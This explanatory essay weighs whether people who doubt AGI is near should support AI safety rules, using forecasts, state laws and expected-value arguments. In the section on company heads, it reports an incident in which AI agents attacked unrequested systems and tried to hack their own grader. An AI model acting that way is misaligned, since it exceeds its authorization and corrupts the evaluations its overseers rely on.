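# Should People Who Doubt AGI Is Near Support AI Safety Policy? The Decision Rules and the Arguments

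## What a skeptic is deciding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They are doing so partly because they fear that AGI could arrive within a few years and cause great harm, either through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. An AGI skeptic is someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, whatever they think of AI's present harms or usefulness. Skeptics who vote, advise officials or sit in a legislature still have to take some position on these rules. That position depends on the drawbacks of the rules and how bad it would be to be wrong, as well as on the low probability of AGI arriving soon.

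### Four doubts that people confuse

The label "AI skeptic" covers doubt that AGI is near, doubt that it is possible, doubt that it would be dangerous, and doubt that policy would help. Only doubt about nearness makes someone an AGI skeptic in the sense above. (Anyone who thinks AGI impossible qualifies too, since what cannot happen will not happen soon.)

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) starts from a view he is inclined to resist. On this view, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and those machines will transform the world almost at once. The people Williams calls responsible skeptics accept the direction of each claim but dispute its speed and scale. They expect AI to speed up AI research more slowly, the resulting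 abilities to be more uneven, and society to change more gradually. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them. Williams broadly shares their view, but he says that none of their arguments is decisive, and he thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

Doubting that AGI is possible at all is a much stronger position. Williams's responsible skeptics reject it because they see nothing in human abilities that a machine could not in principle reproduce. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, comes closer to it in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025). He calls the evidence for a path to AGI flimsy and complains that observers mistake more plausible sentences for better reasoning, but he does not argue that no machine could ever reach AGI. He also wants policy made before harm occurs, as long as it starts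 from what present systems do. His complaint about plausible sentences has become weaker since October 2025, because fluent wording does not help a mathematical proof pass a computer's line-by-line check. His worry that people trust brittle systems too much does not depend on that complaint.

Whether AI is dangerous is another separate question. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive effect. Most of the experts also think AGI will probably arrive this century. So a person can expect AGI and not fear it much, although a positive effect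 overall is compatible with a small chance of disaster. President Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but he has also called the alarm of AI insiders a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

Someone can accept that AGI is near and dangerous and still think regulation would fail or backfire. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that slowing American companies lets less careful adversaries catch up. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which established firms use safety rules to shut out competitors. Neither argument depends on when AGI will arrive, so people who think it is near and people who doubt it can oppose the same bill.

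### How much doubt is left in late 2026

Skeptics now doubt that AGI is near while AI is progressing very fast. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. Williams lists both results, along with the thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI systems found in widely used software that year. He also cites METR, a research organization that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that the best systems complete half the time has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024.

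A skeptic can accept all of AI's achievements in 2026 and still point out that a machine can often check whether an answer is right in mathematics and software, but not in much other professional work. The two sides disagree about whether that difference will hold AI back for long. The 2026 achievements do not settle the question, but they make it hard to defend the claim that AI is about to stall.

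The best evidence that serious doubt persists is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Its median expert put AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected this, if it happened at all.

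The medians for the year are therefore conditional. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that the panel would agree on the arrival of AGI before 2100. Among experts, the median forecast put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying gives a rough unconditional picture:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The arithmetic is crude because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, it shows that an answer of "2050" is compatible with about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Many people would consider that probability low but not negligible.

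The panel's forecasts of the scale of AI's effects also fall between the extremes. The institute used the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, as a technology of the century. They gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would reach the highest level, that of the rise of humans. Panelists who had answered the same question in the summer of 2025 had since raised their forecasts, the superforecasters more than the experts.

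The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, forecasts a much earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts use different milestones. A machine could replace every researcher at an AI company and still fall short of a first-rate professional in some other office job, or cost too much to run. But Lifland and colleagues expect such a system to set off very rapid further progress, so they still disagree substantially with the 2050 forecast about how AI will develop.

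The survey's panelists also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, and before METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that forecasters have lately tended to expect too little progress, too late. The survey's medians fairly represent informed doubt in the spring of 2026, but the same people might well give earlier dates today.

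### The measures, from cheapest to costliest

Rules meant to guard against AGI range from a duty to publish documents to a prohibition on building it. A skeptic is deciding which of these rules to support, since no legislature is asking for a single "yes" or "no" to the whole range.

**Transparency and incident reporting** cost the least. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. It has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 follows in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier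 developers must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A skeptic can support or oppose New York's AI safety law without deciding whether a model counts as AGI, because the law's triggers are computing power, revenue and harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk. In plain terms, it is a significant and predictable danger that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.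 The model must do so in one of several ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from its developer's control. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which limits what outsiders will learn from them.

Europe combines a voluntary code with a binding law. The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the law, the AI Act.

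**Testing before release** is more burdensome, because it takes time and gives outsiders access to unreleased models. The current American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by a board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In New York, supporters of a proposed second RAISE Act want state-licensed independent auditors and possibly limits on the computing power that AI companies use (StateScoop, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Testing is a light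 burden if the developer only has to publish a bad result, but it becomes a kind of license if a regulator can block the release.

**Limits on closed-loop AI research** target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. The proposal has no legal force. Someone who thinks human researchers will stay indispensable for decades should expect the speed limit to rarely constrain research, though Anthropic expects the opposite.

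**A temporary pause** would stop the training of more capable models for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for one, so far without success. New York has paused certain environmental permits for its largest proposed data centers while officials write rules to protect electricity customers, water supplies and host communities, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). That pause may slow the supply of computing power a little, but it does not limit what anyone may train.

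**A permanent ban** would make AI above some level of capability illegal. Sanders wants this too. The current example is a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar have proposed, which is not law.

Congress could override even the least burdensome state laws with a federal statute (preemption). Amodei wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum standards that states may exceed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agrees with him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Party is a poor predictor of where politicians stand on AI regulation. Some Republicans oppose it on principle, but the Republican governors of Florida and Utah are pressing ahead with state rules.

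### The company heads ask for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, within nine hours, the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed slower progress at the frontier. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published an essay in the morning, Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed around midday, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening but said the details needed work.

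They endorsed pacing, which is milder than a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each company would give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where current law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

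Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, and they should carry different weight with a skeptic. The first is that AI has sped up its own development since about the summer of 2026. A person who doubts that this feedback will go far can discount that reason. The second is what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could seize control of the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A skeptic can doubt that forecast, but the incident has already happened, and a swarm would not need to be AGI to repeat it on a larger scale.

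It is harder to say how much weight the calls deserve as testimony. The executives know their own systems better than outsiders do, and slower progress would cost them money. But they also gain from the belief that their products are immensely powerful, and perhaps from rules that smaller rivals could not afford. As a test, Sacks proposed that same night that OpenAI and Anthropic slow down without waiting for government. If they didn't, he said, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is a little unfair, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Amodei's plan depends on coordination for that reason. He concedes that countries face the same problem, since democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

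### A table of losses

Comparing decision rules requires numbers. Those below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured anything like them. Each number is a loss, so smaller is better. "Soon" can mean within about ten years, roughly the working life of a law passed now.

| | AGI does not come soon | AGI comes soon |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 0 | 1000 |
| Light oversight | 1 | 700 |
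| Strict limits | 350 | 400 |

Light oversight means low-burden measures such as transparency duties, incident reporting, independent testing and whistleblower protection. Strict limits are burdensome measures, such as a pause on frontier development or a licensing regime for it. A speed limit on closed-loop research would fall between the two, and the table has no row for it.

The baseline, 0, is a future in which AGI does not arrive and nobody has spent anything on guarding against it. With light oversight in the same future, society loses 1, which covers the staff who write the reports, the officials who read them and the occasional delayed product. With strict limits, it loses 350, because the country has held back a useful technology to prevent something that was not coming. Medicines arrive later than they could have, firms elsewhere take the market, and license holders face less competition.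 Amodei argues for a slower pace, but he also gives an example of the harm delay can do, writing that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The 1000 is the harm to expect if AGI comes soon and no new rules are in place. It averages over futures in which little goes wrong and futures in which a great deal does, so it does not assume that AGI is certain to bring catastrophe. Light oversight reduces the expected loss to 700, where 1 is again the cost of the rules and 699 is harm that happens anyway. The reduction comes from warnings that reach someone in time, such as an incident report that leads other companies to check their own systems, or a warning from an employee who can speak without losing a job. Most of the harm remains because a duty to report a danger does not require anyone to stop.

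Strict limits still leave a loss of 400. If the limits themselves cause a loss of 350 whether or not AGI is near, the other 50 is the harm they fail to prevent. That harm could come from developers who carry on in countries outside the regime, thieves who copy an existing model, or a licensed company that turns out to be careless. Putting it at only 50 out of 1000 favors strict limits, and a person who expects China to ignore them would use a much larger figure.

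The four doubts affect the table in three ways. Someone who doubts that AGI is near, or that it is possible at all, would keep all six numbers but give the right-hand column less weight. Someone who doubts the danger would lower the 1000, and the 700 with it. Someone who doubts that policy helps would keep the 1000 but raise the figures below it. If light oversight prevented nothing, its entry would be 1001, and if strict limits gave a reckless rival the lead, the entry for strict limits could be even higher.

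The table also leaves out harm from AI that is not AGI and the possibility of revising the decision later.

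## Expected value: when a small probability is enough

The most familiar rule for choosing under uncertainty is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In a table of losses, the best option is the one with the smallest expected loss. A skeptic assigns a low probability to the column in which AGI comes soon, but if the losses there are large enough, they can still determine which option is best.

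### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that AGI comes soon, so that 1 − p is the probability that it doesn't. In the invented table above, light oversight has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p) + 700 × p, which simplifies to 1 + 699p. The same step for each policy gives:

- no new rules: 1000p
- light oversight: 1 + 699p
- strict limits: 350 + 50p

The break-even probability is the value of p at which two policies have the same expected loss. For no new rules and light oversight, the calculation is:

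- 1000p = 1 + 699p
- 301p = 1
- p = 1/301, or about 0.33%

Anyone who puts the probability of AGI soon above 0.33% should prefer light oversight to no new rules. This threshold is the extra cost of light oversight (1) divided by the extra harm it prevents if AGI comes (301). Strict limits cost 349 more than light oversight and prevent 649 more harm if AGI comes, so they are the better choice only above 349/649, or about 54%. They are better than no new rules above about 37%, but between 37% and 54% light oversight is better than either.

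The expected losses at three probabilities are:

| | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 1.00 | 10.00 | 200.00 |
| Light oversight | 1.70 | 7.99 | 140.80 |
| Strict limits | 350.05 | 350.50 | 360.00 |

Someone who puts the chance of AGI soon at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% both think it very unlikely, and they may agree about every loss in the table. Under the expected-value rule, though, the first should oppose light oversight and the second should support it. The rule is therefore useful only to someone who can tell whether the chance is closer to 0.1% or 1%, which is hard for an event without precedent. The 20% column is close to the chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey. Even at that probability, strict limits do much worse than light oversight.

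The first break-even probability is calculated from the harm that light oversight prevents (301), rather than the full harm (1000). Even a terrible danger is no reason to adopt rules if no rule can reduce it.

### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe are longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's long-term future goes. One longtermist argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Suppose that counting those people makes every harm from AGI in the table a thousand times larger, while the costs of the rules stay the same. The break-even probability between strict limits and light oversight then falls from 54% to about 0.05%, so even the skeptic at 0.1% should support strict limits.

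Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments cannot use this argument, because voters would not accept the extreme sacrifices it would justify by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley instead use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

That method relies on the value of a statistical life. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, often from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley apply such a value to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people:

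1. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and project that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. They assume that the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
3. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, this saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
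4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. They discount this by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive today. Their share of the benefit, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider several of these inputs too cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

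The second step is the weakest. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but the figure rests on their judgment.

An AGI skeptic will also object to the risk estimates behind the argument. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together they give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's 10% for AI is a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most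 speculative of the three. They also concede that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. If so, spreading the risk evenly over the century overstates it for this decade.

But AI accounts for very little of the package's cost, with at most $10 billion going to research on AI safety and governance. If reducing the risk by 1 in 1,000 is worth $646 billion, then a reduction of about 1 in 65,000 is enough to justify spending $10 billion. A skeptic who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving this decade, and accepts Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, should put the total risk at 0.2%. The research would have to remove only about 0.8% of that risk to be worth its cost. If the skeptic instead gives AGI a 0.1% chance, the research would have to remove about 8% of the risk, which is a lot to expect from a research program but not absurd.

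This argument supports research and preparation much more than it supports restriction. Among the policies that would cost the present generation too much, Shulman and Thornley include paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. In the running example, their case supports measures that cost about as much as light oversight.

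### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums for AI alone. He also starts with the value of a statistical life, using $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the next 10 to 20 years, this comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income each year.

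Jones uses Covid-19 to show that societies do make sacrifices on this scale. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and in an earlier paper he and two colleagues estimated that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

The value of avoiding a risk is the most that anyone should pay to remove all of it. To find out how much to spend when money removes only some of it, Jones builds a model in which a single risk of extinction comes at the end of a period of about ten years. Society can spend part of its income during that period to make the risk smaller, with diminishing returns. If society spends G years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in his model is:

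remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

Here δ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, δ is 1%, and φ and ξ are each one half. As he notes in slides from August 2025, spending a whole year's GDP then lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%.

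With these inputs, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Halving the initial risk lowers that figure to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the figure to 23.2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the original 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%, where the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

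Judging by the paper's own inputs, these percentages are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the baseline, it would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The error appears to come from mismatched units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefit look ten times larger than it is. When the units match, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. With the same assumptions about effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is above roughly 2.4%. The simulations have the same problem.

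Jones's starting point still holds after this correction. By the standard American method, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, so a cheap way to remove much of that risk would be well worth the money. He also cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A risk that high would still justify spending in the corrected model, though an AGI skeptic's estimate probably would not.

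In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that large actions are worthwhile "even if the probability is 1%", and he recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He meant a 1% probability of extinction, not of AGI arriving soon. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving soon, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, should put the risk of extinction at 0.2%. In Jones's baseline model, the best amount to spend at that level of risk is zero, even without the correction. Jones himself gives a risk of 0.1% as an example of such a case.

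Shulman and Thornley can justify spending at lower risks because they assume that the money achieves much more. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley's package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, for which proven measures exist. Still, the gap comes mostly from different guesses about what the money would accomplish and has little to do with how likely AGI is.

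In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as he assumes. Her evidence is asteroid defense, which also protects everyone on Earth at once. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion to lower the chance of a collision that would devastate the country by about 1 in 80,000 over ten years. That implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone with a decade less to live.

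Low spending on asteroids does not prove that low spending is right. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of the individual deaths. She also points to free-riding. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country too, so each has a reason to let others pay. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own developers may make others more eager to press ahead.

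### Chappell's minimal argument

A person who distrusts all these dollar figures can still ask whether a small chance of disaster deserves attention. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to show that it does with as few assumptions as possible. His argument concerns artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and has four premises:

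1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it. Reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that no one can be confident humanity would survive for long afterward.
3. Even if progress is gradual, humanity could slowly lose control of its own future.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control. Such risks call for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to make the risk credible.

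Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. He doesn't specify the measures, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

Chappell says that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually cannot tell whether their disagreement is empirical (the risk is negligible) or decision-theoretic (society should ignore the risk even though it isn't negligible). In the running example, someone who disagrees empirically puts p well below 1/301 or thinks AGI would do little harm, while someone who disagrees on decision theory accepts the numbers but refuses to base the decision on expected loss. Chappell finds both positions unreasonable.

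Empirical estimates can differ widely, as the replies to his post show. Vasco Grilo guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. By Shulman and Thornley's method, eliminating that risk would be worth about $117 million to Americans. That would pay for some research, and Grilo favors some investigation and precaution, but he rejects the word "urgent".

A commenter, the AI researcher fergusq, also gives an empirical answer. Fergusq says that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is evidence to raise it, and that progress in language models is not such evidence because they lack abilities that AGI would need. Chappell replies that superintelligence is more likely in a decade when AI progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The exchange took place in January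 2026, and the mathematical results of that autumn support Chappell's side, since they make it hard to treat the 2020s as an ordinary decade.

But fergusq has a second objection, which would apply even if the probability were 1%. Safety work already receives a lot of money, and fergusq thinks most of it has no measurable effect on the risk, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. This objection doesn't obviously fit as an answer to Chappell's question. It is an empirical claim about whether safety work helps, and a person can make it while taking the danger seriously and accepting the expected-value rule. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about safety research to comment.

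### Whether the spending reduces the risk

The fullest version of this objection is *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, an essay on the blog Strange Cosmos. Its author thinks dangerous AGI is highly unlikely within a decade, but gives the title's question a qualified yes. The author would have society start by giving no more than a few million dollars to academic researchers, who would study from scratch whether AGI is likely or dangerous. The author objects that people invoke precaution to support projects that assume much more, namely that AGI is close, will come from today's methods, and will have goals that differ from ours. As a parody, the author imagines asking for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, could make AGI safer, "just in case it saves the world", a request that someone who believes in precaution could still turn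 down.

The author also imagines people in the 1890s who correctly fear that someone will invent a bomb able to destroy a city, and worry that it might go off by accident. Because they know nothing of nuclear physics, they can do almost nothing to prevent such an accident, whereas engineers in the 1940s could do a great deal. If people today are equally ignorant about how AGI will work, money spent on safety now may achieve far less than the same money spent later.

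The analogy is strongest against technical research on the inner workings of a machine that nobody can yet describe, and weaker against light oversight, most of which does not require knowing how AGI will work. Employees can report dangers and companies can disclose accidents whatever the system's design. The essay praises asteroid-detecting telescopes and volcano monitoring because they gather information before anyone decides on a larger response. Incident reporting does the same for AI, so a skeptic who accepts the essay's reasoning has some grounds to support it.

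People who take the risk more seriously have also asked what a large budget would buy. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, whereas the nature of an investment in AI safety is less clear. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, so their cost includes any benefits they delay. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, which he thinks will not happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, a government could accept Jones's case for spending and find little to spend the money on except something close to strict limits.

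A big budget could even do harm. In a forum discussion of Jones's paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), one commenter observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and would worry that a sudden $100 billion a year might leave the world less safe than spending nothing. Another points out that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, far less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. American agencies would not normally make that comparison, since they mostly count American lives, but a skeptic deciding where to donate might.

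A skeptic using expected value therefore needs as much evidence for the estimate that light oversight prevents 301 units of harm as for the probability of AGI. The less harm a measure prevents, the higher that probability must be to justify it. Some evidence of how well a measure works can come from existing AI systems. If other companies read the report of an incident like the attack by AI agents that alarmed Amodei, and fix the same weakness in their own systems, a skeptic can see that reporting works without believing anything about when AGI will arrive.

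## How far a skeptic can rely on a low probability

In the running example, the case for light oversight depends on whether the chance of AGI soon is above the break-even probability of about 0.33%. Most people could not defend their estimate of that chance to within a factor of ten, and some critics conclude that policymakers should not use such numbers at all. Anyone who argues that the chance is 0.1% may also have made a mistake in the argument. Some skeptics put the chance even lower and refuse to base any decision on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

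### Probabilities without a reference class or a model

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The forecaster might count how often similar events (the "reference class") happened in the past, as a car insurer does, or derive the probability from a model that people have good reason to trust. Without either, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgment and point to a record of good forecasts.

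Astronomers can justify an estimate of how likely an asteroid is to end civilization, even though no one has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

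That leaves judgment, and judgments differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart.

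A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimate of extinction risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Since they differ only on rare events, their scores are almost identical. Being 95% sure which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let the public track who predicts well. But this tracking works only for events that happen often enough to check, which excludes extinction.

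This critique applies mainly to the losses of 1000 and 700 in the right-hand column of the running example, and less to p, because Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction, whereas p is the probability that AGI arrives soon. They approve of forecasting AI milestones, where a forecaster can build up a record, as long as the milestone is meaningful. Their example of a bad milestone is a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is far more demanding, since it covers every primarily non-physical occupation. A reader commenting under the essay raises another problem with estimating the losses, which is that companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so nobody can say what the risk would be if no one worked to reduce it.

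The critique doesn't support a low number either, because if 10% is a guess, so is 0.1%. Another commenter asked whether uncertainty doesn't also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's own confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a serious argument against strict limits, which would stop people from doing work that may be harmless, but a much weaker one against a duty to report accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support some measures of that sort.

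### An asteroid, a nuclear war and a regulator

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish speculative risks from stochastic ones. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. This risk was speculative because the asteroid was either on a collision course or not, and the 2% expressed the astronomers' ignorance of its path, which further measurements removed. If an analyst gives nuclear war, a stochastic risk, a 10% chance in the next decade, the figure mostly reflects choices and accidents that haven't happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

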